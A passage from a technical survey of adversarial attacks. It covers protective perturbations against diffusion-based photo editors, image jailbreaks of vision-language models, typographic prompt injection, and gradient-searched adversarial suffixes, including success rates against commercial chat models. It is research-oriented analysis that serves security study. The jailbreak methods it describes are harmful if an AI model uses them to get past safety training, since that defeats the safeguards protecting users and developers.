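However, the encoder alone does not easily explain the transfer results in the same study. Encoder attacks computed on Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 and 2.1 all gave version 1.5 scores between 33.82 and 33.84, which suggests that the three versions have the same encoder or nearly the same one. Perturbations aimed at the denoiser of version 2.1 lowered that version's score from 32.03 to 27.98, but they lowered version 1.5's score only from 34.74 to 33.94. If these perturbations had worked through the encoder alone,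 both scores should have fallen substantially. More likely, the encoder does most of the enlarging of the perturbation, while the denoiser determines which changes to the latent do damage.

### Models that work directly on pixels

Removing the encoder tests its role more directly. Some diffusion models still add and remove noise in pixel space, without an encoder, as Ho and colleagues did in 2020. In *Pixel is a Barrier*, Xue and Chen (2024) attacked several of these models along with latent ones, targeting the denoiser's training error in both cases. They measured the damage with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of features that an image classifier extracts from two sets of images. FID rises as the edited images become less like ordinary pictures.

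| Model | Works on | No attack | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | latent | 44 | 114 | 178 | 225 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | latent | 45 | 113 | 179 | 226 |
| DiT-XL/2, a diffusion transformer | latent | 131 | 167 | 186 | 220 |
| Guided Diffusion | pixels | 109 | 109 | 110 | 110 |
| DeepFloyd IF, first stage | pixels | 186 | 187 | 188 | 188 |
| DeepFloyd IF, second stage | pixels | 85 | 87 | 82 | 86 |

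The models start from different values because they have different resolutions and training data, and because Xue and Chen tested them on different sets of pictures, so the values in each row can only be compared with the first value in that row. All three latent models deteriorated steadily as the budget grew, including the one with a transformer as its denoiser, while the three pixel models hardly changed. Two stronger attacks also failed on pixel models. One was the compute-intensive version of PhotoGuard, which calculates gradients through the whole editing process.

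This is strong evidence that these attacks succeed because of the encoder, but weaker evidence about why the encoder is vulnerable. The models differ in more than the encoder, and nobody in this comparison retrained an encoder to resist small changes, so the weakness could come from the compression itself or from how developers train encoders.

Xue and Chen suggest that pixel models resist attacks because the perturbation reaches the denoiser mixed with random noise, which the denoiser has learned to remove. For a single pixel on a scale from −1 to 1, a budget of 16/255 allows a change of about 0.125. At step 500 of the schedule described earlier, the program multiplies the picture by 0.28 and the noise by 0.96. This shrinks the change to 0.035, and the noise on the same pixel is typically 27 times larger.

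The noise protects less than that estimate suggests. A colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels contains 196,608 numbers, and an attacker can choose the sign of the change to each one. As a single vector, these changes have a length of about 0.035 × √196,608, or 16, while the noise in that direction has a typical size of only 0.96. Tailored changes are much more effective than random ones against image classifiers for the same reason. Noise alone therefore cannot hide the perturbation, and the robustness of pixel models must also depend on how their denoisers have learned to handle such patterns. A different search might find patterns that they handle badly.

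### A search aimed at the denoiser's features

Shih, Peng and colleagues (2024) agree in *Pixel Is Not a Barrier* that ordinary PGD barely affects pixel models, but they found a search that works on them. It pushes apart the features that the original and altered pictures produce in the middle of the denoiser, instead of raising the error in the final noise prediction. They measured the separation as a distance between feature distributions.

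Shih and colleagues also replaced the usual budget, which caps the change to each pixel. Such a cap treats all changes of the same size alike, whether or not people would notice them. They instead limited the change in the features that an image classifier extracts, as a stand-in for human perception. In the final version of the method, they searched in the latent space of an autoencoder separate from the model under attack and decoded the result to pixels. The autoencoder served only to keep the altered picture natural.

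The tests used models that generate churches, cats and faces, with 30 pictures for each. The next table gives two measures for faces and churches. The first is the structural similarity between the altered photograph and the original, where 1 means identical and a high value means the change is hard to see. The second is the CLIP similarity between the edit of the altered photograph and the edit of the original, where a low value means the attack succeeded.

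| Attack | Faces, photograph | Faces, edit | Churches, photograph | Churches, edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDM | 0.48 | 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.93 |
| Xue and colleagues' method | 0.25 | 0.96 | 0.39 | 0.91 |
| Feature attack | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Feature attack with latent search | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

The two older methods visibly damaged the photographs but barely changed the edits. The feature attack changed the edits considerably with less visible damage. Searching in the latent space made the perturbation harder to see but somewhat weaker. The perturbations also transferred to another model. When Shih and colleagues computed them on the church model and tested them on a bedroom model, the similarity between edits rose only from 0.81 to 0.85.

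The claim that small perturbations cannot affect pixel models is wrong, but much of Xue and Chen's argument still holds. The successful attacks were on small models, each trained on one kind of picture. On DeepFloyd IF, which generates images from prompts and is closer to a commercial system, the new attack left a similarity of 0.86. The older method reached 0.79, but only by spoiling the photograph. The two studies also use different kinds of perturbation budget, so comparing the budgets doesn't show how much harder a pixel model is to attack than a latent one. A latent model is clearly much more vulnerable to ordinary PGD, and the encoder is the best explanation.

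The result from Shih and colleagues also weakens an argument from the earlier dispute. Xue and colleagues attacked the latent directly by raising the error in the predicted noise, and when the attack failed, they concluded that the denoiser was robust. Shih and colleagues showed that a denoiser that resists this attack can still fail under a different one. Yang and colleagues found a possible reason by tracking perturbations through the denoiser of a pixel model. The difference between the original and altered pictures was small in the first half of the network, grew large in the second half, and shrank again before the output. They think the shortcuts that carry early features straight to late layers dilute the disturbance. An attack based only on the output would then get a weak signal, even where the features inside the network change a lot.

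### Editors that attend to the photograph

Newer editors such as Flux Kontext never add noise to the photograph's tokens, and process them in the same attention computation as the text and the new image. If noise were the main protection, these editors should be easier to attack than SDEdit.

Flux Kontext at first looked harder to attack. In *DeContext as Defense*, Shen, Cui and Yang (2025) ran ordinary PGD against the model's training error, an attack they call Diff-PGD. The edited portraits were slightly blurred and oddly lit, but the people remained recognisable. On one set of celebrity portraits, a face recognition network gave the original and edited faces an average similarity of 0.79 without the attack and 0.68 with it.

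They then removed the attention from the new image's tokens to the photograph's tokens and left the rest of the model's computation unchanged. The output no longer resembled the person and depended only on the prompt. This is good causal evidence that the photograph influences the output mainly through attention.

DeContext achieves a similar effect from outside the model, by altering the photograph. It searches for a perturbation that lowers the share of attention each position in the new image gives to the photograph's tokens, averaged over positions, heads and layers. The perturbation has to work for unseen prompts, so Shen and colleagues drew a different editing instruction and different noise at every step of the search. Face similarity fell to 0.12. On a second editor, Step1X-Edit, it fell from 0.62 to 0.13.

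Gradients show that the photograph has the most influence in the early denoising steps, when the new image is still almost pure noise. Its influence also varies by layer. Flux Kontext has 19 layers with separate weights for text and image tokens, followed by 38 layers with shared weights. With the same budget, perturbations that lowered attention in all 19 layers of the first group left a face similarity of 0.52, while those that targeted the earlier layers of the second group reduced it to 0.13.

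### Forcing the editor to copy

Attention weights sum to one, so whatever the photograph loses goes to the other tokens. Suppose a position in the new image gives 0.5 of its attention to the text, 0.3 to the new image and 0.2 to the photograph. If the photograph's share drops to zero, the remaining shares are divided by 0.8:

$$\left(\frac{0.5}{0.8},\ \frac{0.3}{0.8},\ 0\right)=(0.625,\ 0.375,\ 0).$$

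The instruction now has a quarter more influence than before. In *Copying as Defense*, Abdel Magid, Chun and colleagues (2026) saw this as a flaw in DeContext, because an editor that ignores the photograph can still carry out a harmful instruction by inventing the missing content.

With the photograph's share manually set to zero in the first layers, Flux Kontext still produced plausible images that followed the instruction. With the share set to one, the model gradually stopped editing and reproduced the photograph as the change was extended to more layers. When a completely black picture replaced the photograph, setting the share to zero still produced a new image that matched the instruction, while setting it to one produced a black image.

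Averaging over the whole picture is also a problem, because much of the picture may be background. Flux Kontext represents a picture of 512 by 512 pixels with 1,024 tokens. The person covered 944 of them in one close-up of a face, but only 322 in one full-body photograph, where the face covered 49. If attention were spread evenly over the second photograph, a search could cut the average by 69 percent by suppressing only the background.

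Copying-as-Defense (CaD) therefore pushes the other way and treats each position separately. If $m_q$ is the share that position $q$ in the new image gives to the photograph, the search reduces

$$\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{q\in T}(1-m_q)^2$$

over the new image's positions $T$, averaged over heads and a few early layers. The square makes neglected positions expensive. Ten positions with a share of 0.9 each contribute an average of 0.01. Nine positions with a share of 1 and one with a share of 0 have the same average share, but they contribute 0.1. The search also needs only the first few layers of the model, which makes each step roughly twice as fast as a step of DeContext.

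Abdel Magid and colleagues tested 20 portraits and 30 synthetic full-body pictures with 15 instructions each, at a budget of 12/255. A vision-language model judged an edit successful if it carried out the instruction and preserved the person's identity and the rest of the picture. FIBO Edit, the second editor, is also a diffusion transformer.

| Editor and pictures | Unprotected | PhotoGuard | Diff-PGD | DeContext | CaD |
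|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flux Kontext, portraits | 82.0% | 78.0% | 52.0% | 21.0% | 16.0% |
| Flux Kontext, full-body | 81.6% | 81.8% | 44.2% | 24.9% | 5.1% |
| FIBO Edit, portraits | 80.0% | 82.3% | 52.7% | 59.7% | 18.3% |
| FIBO Edit, full-body | 81.8% | 81.3% | 47.6% | 66.4% | 56.4% |
| Average | 81.4% | 80.9% | 49.1% | 43.0% | 24.0% |

PhotoGuard, which attacks only the encoder, hardly affected these editors, although such attacks do great damage to Stable Diffusion. One possible reason is that these editors' encoders lose less information. Flux Kontext's latent has 16 numbers for each eight-by-eight block of pixels, while Stable Diffusion's has four. PhotoGuard's perturbations were also less visible than those of the other methods, so it may not have used its full budget. The encoder may still matter, because the other methods also change pixels and rely on it to carry those changes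 into the attention layers.

Ordinary PGD did better in these tests than Shen and colleagues' account suggests. It nearly halved the success rate, and on full-body pictures in FIBO Edit it beat both attention methods. The discrepancy comes partly from how success is measured, since a judge can fail an edit because of blur and artefacts even when a recognition network still recognises the face.

A controlled comparison supports raising the photograph's share of attention instead of lowering it. With the same early layers, budget and number of steps, lowering the share reduced edit success on full-body pictures only from 81.6 to 80.7 percent, while raising it reduced success to 5.1 percent. Lowering attention is fairly effective in later layers, where DeContext reduced success to 24.9 percent on the same pictures. Abdel Magid and colleagues cite an analysis by Ge and colleagues of the related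 model FLUX.2, in which the text tokens absorb content from the photograph within the first few layers and carry it to the output. Blocking only the direct route from the photograph would not remove information that had already moved to other tokens.

It is less certain that the protected editors copy their input. A faithful copy would preserve the face, but face similarity under CaD in Flux Kontext was 0.33 for portraits and 0.27 for full-body pictures, about the same as under DeContext. Abdel Magid and colleagues describe the output as a lossy copy and report visible artefacts in FIBO Edit. The perturbation evidently stops the edit but also degrades the image the model reproduces, so the manual intervention explains only part of the perturbation's effect.

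This weakness is more clearly linked to the architecture than the encoder's is. In the older cross-attention design, the keys and values come only from the text, so a photograph can change where a position attends within the prompt but cannot take attention away from the prompt as a whole. When the text and photograph share one sequence, the photograph can take attention from the prompt, because a single softmax divides a fixed total among all the tokens. Automatically found suffixes seem to work through the same competition in language models. Training determines how large a share the photograph normally gets, and a developer could retrain an editor to resist known perturbations, but the competition would remain as long as the instruction and photograph share the softmax. So far, the evidence that this competition matters comes from three editors, and the evidence for copying comes from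 only two.

### Removing a perturbation

A protective perturbation has to survive any processing after the picture is published, but even ordinary processing can weaken it. In tests by Zhang, Xu and colleagues, the CLIP score after the denoiser attack was 29.89. Randomly resizing the photograph and padding its edges raised the score to 33.84, recovering about four fifths of the loss. JPEG compression and added noise each raised it only to 30.75.

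Purification is more thorough. It adds a little noise to the whole picture, then uses a diffusion model to remove it. The noise disrupts the fine pattern of the perturbation, and the model replaces that pattern with detail typical of ordinary pictures. Xue and Chen compared purification with simpler treatments on pictures with perturbations of up to 16/255. The table gives the FID of images edited after each treatment. Edits of unperturbed pictures had an FID of 166.

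| Treatment before editing | AdvDM | PhotoGuard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 297 | 375 |
| JPEG compression | 296 | 359 |
| Cropping and resizing | 210 | 295 |
| Adv-Clean, a filter for fine noise | 243 | 266 |
| Purification with a latent model | 300 | 385 |
| GrIDPure, purification with a pixel model in patches | 200 | 220 |

A stronger pixel model, DeepFloyd IF, lowered the figure for AdvDM to 161, which is as good as with no perturbation. Purification with a latent model made the result slightly worse. The procedure was essentially the same, but the latent model first had to encode the altered picture, and perturbations transfer well between latent models. This is another sign that the older attacks depended heavily on the encoder.

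The feature attack by Shih and colleagues withstood treatment better. The similarity between edits was 0.81 without treatment and 0.79 to 0.80 after JPEG compression, cropping with resizing, or purification with a latent model. Shih and colleagues did not test purification with a pixel model, which worked best against the older attacks. Abdel Magid and colleagues did not test CaD against compression, resizing or purification, so its success rates apply only to pictures that reach the editor unchanged.

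Hönig and colleagues argued in 2025 that protective perturbations are not a reliable defense for artists. The owner of a picture has to choose one perturbation and publish it. Anyone who wants to edit the picture can then try several treatments, or wait for a new model with a different encoder.

But purification changes only the picture, so an encoder that enlarges small changes tenfold still does so after someone has cleaned one photograph. The order of moves also reverses when the attacker uploads the picture. If an online editor purifies every upload in a known way, the attacker can search for a perturbation that works despite the treatment. A perturbation's failure to survive an unexpected resize is little evidence of whether such a search would succeed.

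Yang and colleagues came closest to testing this. They knew which kind of purifier would process the picture, searched for perturbations against the purifier itself, and found it much harder to attack than Stable Diffusion. The purifier works on pixels, so it has no vulnerable encoder. Nobody fine-tunes it on the altered picture, so the perturbation cannot change its weights. It also starts from a picture with only moderate noise, in which the large shapes are already fixed, so an attacker can influence little except fine detail.

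Their method, AntiPure, alters the fine patterns in small patches of the purified image. It also makes the purifier less sensitive to the step number, which the purifier normally uses to estimate how much noise to expect. The perturbations survived representative purifiers and distorted the output of models fine-tuned on the purified pictures more than earlier methods did. They did not change the large structures in those pictures, and Yang and colleagues consider such changes infeasible for attacks of this kind.

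## Images as inputs to language models (since 2023)

Flux Kontext puts a photograph's tokens in the same sequence as the prompt, and language models that accept pictures do much the same. These vision-language models usually have three parts. An image encoder, often a version of CLIP's, cuts the picture into patches and produces a vector for each. A small network called the connector converts these vectors to the length of the language model's token embeddings. The language model then processes picture and text together. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Callies and colleagues (2026), in *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models*, write its input as

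$$H_0=[\,P(\phi(x));\;H_0^{t}\,],$$

where $\phi$ is the encoder, $P$ the connector, $x$ the picture and $H_0^{t}$ the embeddings of the text. In the model Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a picture of 448 by 448 pixels becomes 1,024 patches, which the connector merges into 256 vectors of 3,584 numbers each, according to *Corrupted but Correct* (Arokiaraj, Huang and colleagues, 2026).

Each text token's embedding must be one of the 152,064 in this model's vocabulary. The vectors produced from an image need not match any of these, and they change gradually as the pixels change. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr et al., 2023) calls them "soft tokens". Users who can send only text cannot supply arbitrary embeddings. Uploading images lets them supply vectors outside the vocabulary, but only those that the encoder and connector can produce.

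### A finely adjustable input

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. Within a perturbation budget of 8/255, each number can take 17 values, unless it is close to the darkest or brightest value. One picture therefore has up to $17^{150{,}528}$, or about $10^{185{,}217}$, versions that look nearly the same. By comparison, there are about $10^{52}$ possible sequences of ten tokens from Qwen's vocabulary.

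The difficulty of an attack depends more on the gradient than on the number of possible images or texts, because nobody could try them all in either case. An attacker can follow the gradient by changing every pixel slightly, but can change text only by swapping whole tokens. An image also has far more numbers to change, so the effects of many tiny changes can add up, as they do in an image classifier.

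### The white-box attacks of 2023

Carlini and colleagues compared text and image attacks in June 2023. For text, they used existing search methods that could alter up to 30 tokens to make a model write a chosen toxic phrase. The better method succeeded in 84 percent of cases on GPT-2, which had no safety training, but in only 8 percent on Vicuna, a chat model trained to avoid such output. Images found with PGD succeeded every time on four variants of three vision-language models. One of these, MiniGPT-4, contains Vicuna with its weights unchanged, so the image attacks worked on the same language model on which the text attacks had usually failed.

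The pictures started as random noise and had no strict perturbation budget, but the changes needed were still small. LLaVA required the smallest. Carlini and colleagues describe it as ten times more vulnerable than the other models, but the average changes they measured for those models were only about three to four and a half times as large.

They also showed that Vicuna's resistance to text attacks was weak evidence of robustness. Using GPT-2, they built test cases that brute force had already shown to be solvable. The better search method solved only 11 percent of them, or 31 percent when it could use ten times as many tokens. They conjectured that stronger text searches would succeed where these had failed, and the automatically found suffixes published soon afterwards did.

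Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, found that a single image could weaken a model's refusals in general. They optimized the image only to make MiniGPT-4 more likely to produce 66 derogatory sentences. They then paired it with 40 harmful requests, many unrelated to those sentences, and checked the answers by hand. The table shows how often the model complied.

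| Input | Attacks on groups of people | Disinformation | Violence and crime | Hostility to humanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary picture | 26.2% | 48.9% | 50.1% | 20.0% |
| Altered picture, 16/255 | 61.5% | 58.9% | 80.0% | 50.0% |
| Altered picture, 32/255 | 70.0% | 74.4% | 87.3% | 73.3% |
| Altered picture, no limit | 78.5% | 91.1% | 84.0% | 63.3% |
| Text found by search | 58.5% | 68.9% | 24.0% | 26.7% |

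The text search could use 32 tokens, as many positions as the picture occupied, and took about 12 times as much computation. It did worse than the unlimited picture in every column. Qi and colleagues caution that better text searches could narrow the gap. MiniGPT-4 also already answered about half of the requests on disinformation and violence when given an ordinary picture.

### Why the pictures rarely transferred

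Both studies relied mainly on white-box access, although Qi and colleagues found that images made to attack one model also made two others produce more toxic text. Producing toxic text is a looser test than complying with a harmful request.

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tested more than 40 open models to see whether images that jailbreak one model, making it comply with requests it would otherwise refuse, also jailbreak others. Every image worked on the model it was made for, but hardly any worked on other models, even those with the same image encoder or language model. Images made for eight models at once worked on all eight but on none outside the group.

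They then looked for the point at which attacks begin to transfer between models. They used four models with identical starting weights and overlapping training data, and a separate model scored how harmful and useful the answers were. An image made to attack one model raised its score to 87.5 percent and raised the scores of the other three from about 15 percent to between 40 and 60 percent. Extra training also weakened the effect. After two more passes through the same data, the attacked model scored about 40 percent, not far above its normal 30 percent.

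Attack images did not transfer between two models that differed only in whether the connector had first been trained alone before being trained together with the language model. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore suspected that the connector was responsible. They also suggested that images can vary in so many ways that a search can find one that works on each of eight models separately, without exploiting a weakness they share. Consistent with this, attacking eight models took no longer than attacking one.

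Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, developed the suspicion about the connector into a general explanation. Suppose one network computes $w\cdot h$ from an internal vector $h$ of length $H$, and a second computes the same function from a rotated copy of $h$. A change to the input affects both networks equally, but a change $\delta$ added directly to the internal vector shifts the first output by $w\cdot\delta$ and the second by $w\cdot Q\delta$, where $Q$ is the rotation. If $\delta$ is the most damaging change for the first network and $Q$ is random, the ratio of the second shift to the first averages zero and has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt H$. For $H = 3{,}584$, that is about 0.017, so the second output typically shifts by less than 2 percent as much as the first, and half the time in the opposite direction.

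On this account, a picture acts on the language model like a change to its internal vectors. All the models take pixels as input, so the comparison depends on what the connector does. Gupta and colleagues found that no two models they compared had similar picture vectors after the connector. When they skipped the encoder and connector and searched for harmful vectors at that point, the vectors they found did transfer. Vectors placed in front of a text prompt also transferred among 13 fine-tuned versions of one Llama model, whose internal vectors were nearly parallel, but mostly failed to transfer between independently developed models. All the vision-language models had separate connectors, so this evidence does not cover models trained on pictures and text together from the start.

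### Later success with false descriptions

Attacks that make a model misdescribe a picture transfer much better. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered pictures so that models would describe a different, chosen scene. They calculated the changes on openly available CLIP encoders, without using the models they tested. An attack succeeded if a judge model rated the description similar enough to the tested model's own description of the chosen scene.

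With perturbations of 16/255, the attack by Nie and colleagues succeeded 77.1 percent of the time on average across ten commercial models, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1. An earlier method that used the same CLIP encoders reached 36.2 percent. At 8/255, the new attack succeeded 47.7 percent of the time on six of these models. More reasoning did not reliably protect the models. On GPT-5.5, the attack's success rate rose from 64 percent without reasoning to 70 percent with high reasoning effort, presumably because the model was reasoning about a scene it had already misperceived. The perturbations also hid prohibited content from GPT-5.5, which recognised 76.3 percent of unsafe pictures before they were altered and 9.1 percent afterwards.

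Gupta and colleagues' account suggests why this attack works when jailbreak images fail. Developers train every model to describe ordinary scenes correctly, so the connectors in different models have to handle images of a market or a kitchen in much the same way. A perturbation that makes a photograph resemble a market to the encoder can exploit that similarity. No ordinary picture means "stop refusing", so nothing in training makes different models respond alike to a jailbreak image.

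Jailbreaks can transfer between models, however. In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026), an image raised three small commercial models' average rate of harmful answers from 20.0 to 32.3 percent.

### Directions that carry little information

Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues studied where a perturbation goes inside the model. A matrix can stretch some input directions and shrink others, by factors called singular values. For example, a matrix that multiplies the first of two numbers by 10 and the second by 0.001 turns the vector (1, 0) into (10, 0), but it turns (0, 1) into (0, 0.001), which later steps can hardly use. Work on Lipschitz constants concentrates on the large factors. The researchers asked whether attacks also exploit the small ones, by moving information into directions where the next matrix nearly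 erases it.

For $N$ vectors $h_1,\dots,h_N$, each rescaled to length one, and a matrix $B$ whose columns are the chosen directions, their measure amounts to

$$\Psi=\frac{\|B^{\top}h_1\|^2+\dots+\|B^{\top}h_N\|^2}{N},$$

the average share of a vector's squared length that lies in those directions. The vector (3, 4), for example, has a share of $(4/5)^2=0.64$ in the second direction.

The first test applied an existing attack, which only pushes a model's internal vectors away from their usual values, to 100 photographs. For the matrices that open each feed-forward network, the share of the vectors' squared length in the ten directions the matrix shrinks most went up after the attack, while the share in the ten directions it stretches most stayed the same or fell. The attack was not designed to cause this drift, so the result is fair evidence that it happens by itself. The drift did not appear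 in attention layers. Ten directions out of 3,584 hold only about 0.3 percent of a random vector's squared length, so the share can rise a good deal while most of the vector remains in other directions.

The second test deliberately steered the vectors. On Qwen2.5-VL, perturbations that pushed them towards the most strongly shrunk directions spoiled the model's descriptions, while pushing them towards the most strongly stretched directions did little damage. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues had selected layers by how well the attack worked on them, which may have favoured the shrunk directions. Still, on this model, steering alone did more damage than any of the six other attacks tested.

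Compared with the strongest rival attack, the new one reduced the word overlap between descriptions of the altered and original pictures by up to a further 98 percent in Qwen2.5-VL, 19 percent in LLaVA-1.5 and 3 percent in Gemma 3. LLaVA had the largest share of matrices with a singular value below 0.001, at 27.7 percent, compared with 24.9 percent in Qwen and 12.2 percent in Gemma. These counts do not support the paper's explanation that the attack works best on Qwen because Qwen has the most directions that its matrices nearly erase. The mechanism seems real in Qwen, but its effect in Gemma is too small for it to be the general reason why pictures can mislead language models. A feed-forward network also only adds an update to the running vector, so information that one network misses can still reach later layers.

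### A disturbed picture and a correct answer

A perturbation can disturb a model's internal vectors without changing its answer. Arokiaraj and colleagues used perturbations of 16/255 to try to make Qwen2.5-VL-7B caption 200 photographs "A coconut." Their search measured the model's error on each word of that caption when given the words before it. They report that this error could fall nearly to zero while the model still described the photograph correctly when it wrote the whole caption itself.

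To find where the attack failed, the researchers gave the model "A" and ranked all possible next tokens. The token for "coconut" ranked 3,488th out of 152,064 for every photograph, with or without the perturbation. They describe this rank as an architectural constant that is set by the language model's predictions after "A" and that no perturbation of this size can change.

The measurement is probably at fault. Photographs of a truck, a bird and a bed should change the probability of "coconut" at least slightly, yet all 200 gave exactly the same rank, as if the model had not seen them. The rank also conflicts with the reported error, which is close to zero. A token in 3,488th place has a probability of at most 1/3,488, so its error is at least $\ln 3{,}488\approx 8.2$, and the average over the caption's three tokens is at least 2.7. And when the model wrote freely, the target word appeared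 in its descriptions of 38 altered photographs.

The other measurements do depend on the picture. Arokiaraj and colleagues converted internal vectors into token rankings at each layer. Where the picture enters the language model, the perturbation had moved "coconut" up by an average of 5,724 places for the 38 susceptible photographs and 3,619 for a sample of the 153 resistant ones. By the last layer, the word was still 3,754 places higher than normal for the susceptible photographs but 1,580 places lower than normal for the resistant ones. They conclude that the encoder distorts all pictures about equally and that the language model determines which distortions take effect.

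That conclusion goes further than the evidence. They had classed photographs as resistant when a first attack, aimed only at the encoder, made little progress, so the two groups differed at the encoder by definition. A simple classifier could also separate the groups fairly well using the vectors that enter the language model, before any of its layers processed them, although they warn that this test is partly circular. Only nine photographs fit the title, meaning that the attack on the encoder succeeded but the word never appeared.

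The figure of 3,488 therefore gives no information about other models, and a test of one model with one target phrase could not establish a general rule anyway. The broader observation has some independent support. According to the paper, Bailey and colleagues had noticed that in LLaVA-13B a low error during the search did not guarantee the intended output, especially for longer phrases. But Carlini and colleagues succeeded every time on other models with looser limits, so a language model's predictions offer at most partial protection.

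### Written words in pictures

A legible word in an image can mislead a model without any need to finely adjust pixels. If someone sticks a note reading "taxi" on a clock, the model may report a taxi. *QuISE* (2026) traces the finding to Goh and colleagues, who showed in 2021 that misleading labels could override the depicted object in CLIP. In 2022, Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau linked it to the way CLIP's image encoder mixes written and visual concepts. CLIP's training plausibly encourages this, because captions often repeat words visible in the picture, and reading those words helps the model match captions to images.

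*SCAM* (2025) tested the effect with photographs of objects next to handwritten notes. Models of the LLaVA family inherited the weakness from their image encoders, but those with larger language models were less susceptible and understood the written text better. A larger language model can apparently treat the word as writing on the note and still identify the object.

A false label written in an image exploits a different weakness from sensitivity to small pixel changes. People can easily see the text, an attacker can add it without computing gradients, and it would survive resizing or compression that destroys a faint pattern. Making the encoder ignore small changes would leave the text readable. Developers also can't simply remove the model's ability to read, because people want models to read signs and documents. *QuISE* also describes images whose text gives instructions instead of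 a false label, which is a form of prompt injection.

The weakness to misleading text lies at least partly in certain parts of the encoder. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) identified components of CLIP's vision transformer that mainly encode written words. Intervening on them without further training made object classification considerably more robust and improved several vision-language models' answers about pictures with misleading text. Since this reduces the weakness without changing the encoder's design, the weakness depends heavily on what the encoder has learned.

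### Hardening the image encoder

One defence purifies the image before it reaches the language model, without changing the model. Qi and colleagues tested this by purifying their adversarial images with Stable Diffusion 1.5. With an ordinary image, 34.8 percent of MiniGPT-4's outputs were toxic. A perturbation of 16/255 raised this to 53.6 percent, and purification at a medium noise level lowered it to 37.5 percent. Purification with a latent model had failed to protect image editors, possibly because those perturbations targeted an encoder very similar to the purifier's. The perturbations against MiniGPT-4 targeted a different encoder. The attack was also not designed to withstand purification, so the result is a best case for the defence.

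The alternative is to retrain the encoder, through which every perturbation has to pass. The method that Abad Rocamora and colleagues used for CLIP's text encoder has a direct counterpart for pictures, which is to minimise

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big\|\phi_{\mathrm{new}}(x+\delta)-\phi_{\mathrm{old}}(x)\big\|^2$$

over many pictures $x$. As with LEAF, the rest of the model can stay as it is. In 2023, Qi and colleagues considered adversarial training too expensive for models of this size and noted that most such defences assume a fixed list of classes. This objective needs no classes and trains only the encoder. It still requires a search for every training picture, and ten search steps would make training roughly eleven times as expensive.

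If the new encoder's output moved a third as far for the same pixel change, an attacker would need about three times the change to disturb the language model as much. That should help most against hidden perturbations such as those of Nie and colleagues. It would help less against a user who uploads a picture to break the model's refusals, because that user has no reason to keep the changes small. Arokiaraj and colleagues argue that hardening the encoder is not enough. Their evidence about the language model is too weak to show this, but attacks that use large visible patterns or written words support the same conclusion.

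The drawback is lost detail. Ilyas and colleagues showed that some faint patterns help a network on ordinary pictures, so an encoder that learns to ignore them will probably become somewhat less accurate. LEAF slightly reduced accuracy for text in the same way. For pictures, part of the loss comes from the objective itself, which trains the encoder to give nearly the same vector to any two pictures that differ by less than the budget, even when the difference is real detail in the subject. At 8/255, that includes any detail less than about 3 percent lighter or darker than its surroundings, such as a faint shadow on a medical scan.

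## Automatically found suffixes and the limits of safety training (since 2023)

In June 2023, Carlini and colleagues suspected that Vicuna had withstood their text attacks only because the search methods were weak. A month later, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presented a stronger search that broke Vicuna's safety training almost every time. The search finds an adversarial suffix, a string that usually looks like nonsense but makes a chat model comply with a harmful request when added to it.

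### Finding tokens with gradients

Automatic searches for adversarial text are older than chat models. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) describes a search for "universal triggers", short sequences of tokens that push a model towards a chosen output whatever text they accompany.

An attacker cannot change a token slightly, as PGD changes a pixel, but someone with the model's weights can calculate a gradient for the token's embedding. Let $L$ be an error that is low when the model produces the output the attacker wants. Replacing a token that has embedding $e$ with one that has embedding $e'$ changes this error by approximately

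$$(e'-e)^\top\nabla_e L .$$

Suppose the current embedding is (0.2, 0.5) and the gradient of the attacker's loss is (1, −2). For a candidate token at (0.1, 0.9), the estimated change in loss is 1 × (−0.1) + (−2) × 0.4 = −0.9, which is promising. For a token at (0.6, 0.4), the estimate is +0.6, so that swap would probably hurt the attack. Rating the whole vocabulary this way takes one dot product per token, which is far less computation than running the model on every possible swap.

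The estimate is rough because a gradient describes the effect of small changes, and tokens lie far apart in embedding space. The search therefore uses the estimate only to pick candidates, then runs the model to check them.

Wallace and colleagues tested models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. On pairs where it does, adding a single word cut average accuracy from 89.94 to 0.55 percent. One of the three models was not used in the search for these words, but it lost just as much accuracy as the other two. Many of the words matched known biases in the training data, which suggests that training is a cause. Most of the models Wallace and colleagues attacked were not transformers, so the weakness cannot depend on the transformer design alone.

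Zou and colleagues used a similar search to make a chat model more likely to begin its answer by agreeing to the request, hoping that it would then comply. A single suffix, found with 25 harmful requests, made Vicuna 7B comply with 98 percent of 100 new requests and Llama 2 7B Chat with 84 percent. The best earlier method reached 98 percent on Vicuna and 35 percent on Llama 2. The two models have nearly the same architecture, so Llama 2's greater resistance to the older method must come mostly from its training.

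The suffixes also worked on commercial models that nobody outside the companies could inspect. Zou and colleagues searched for suffixes on Vicuna and a second family of open models, then tested them on 388 requests. In the last column, an attack counts as successful if any of several suffixes worked.

| Model | Request alone | Best single suffix | Any of several suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
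| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |
| Claude Instant 1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |

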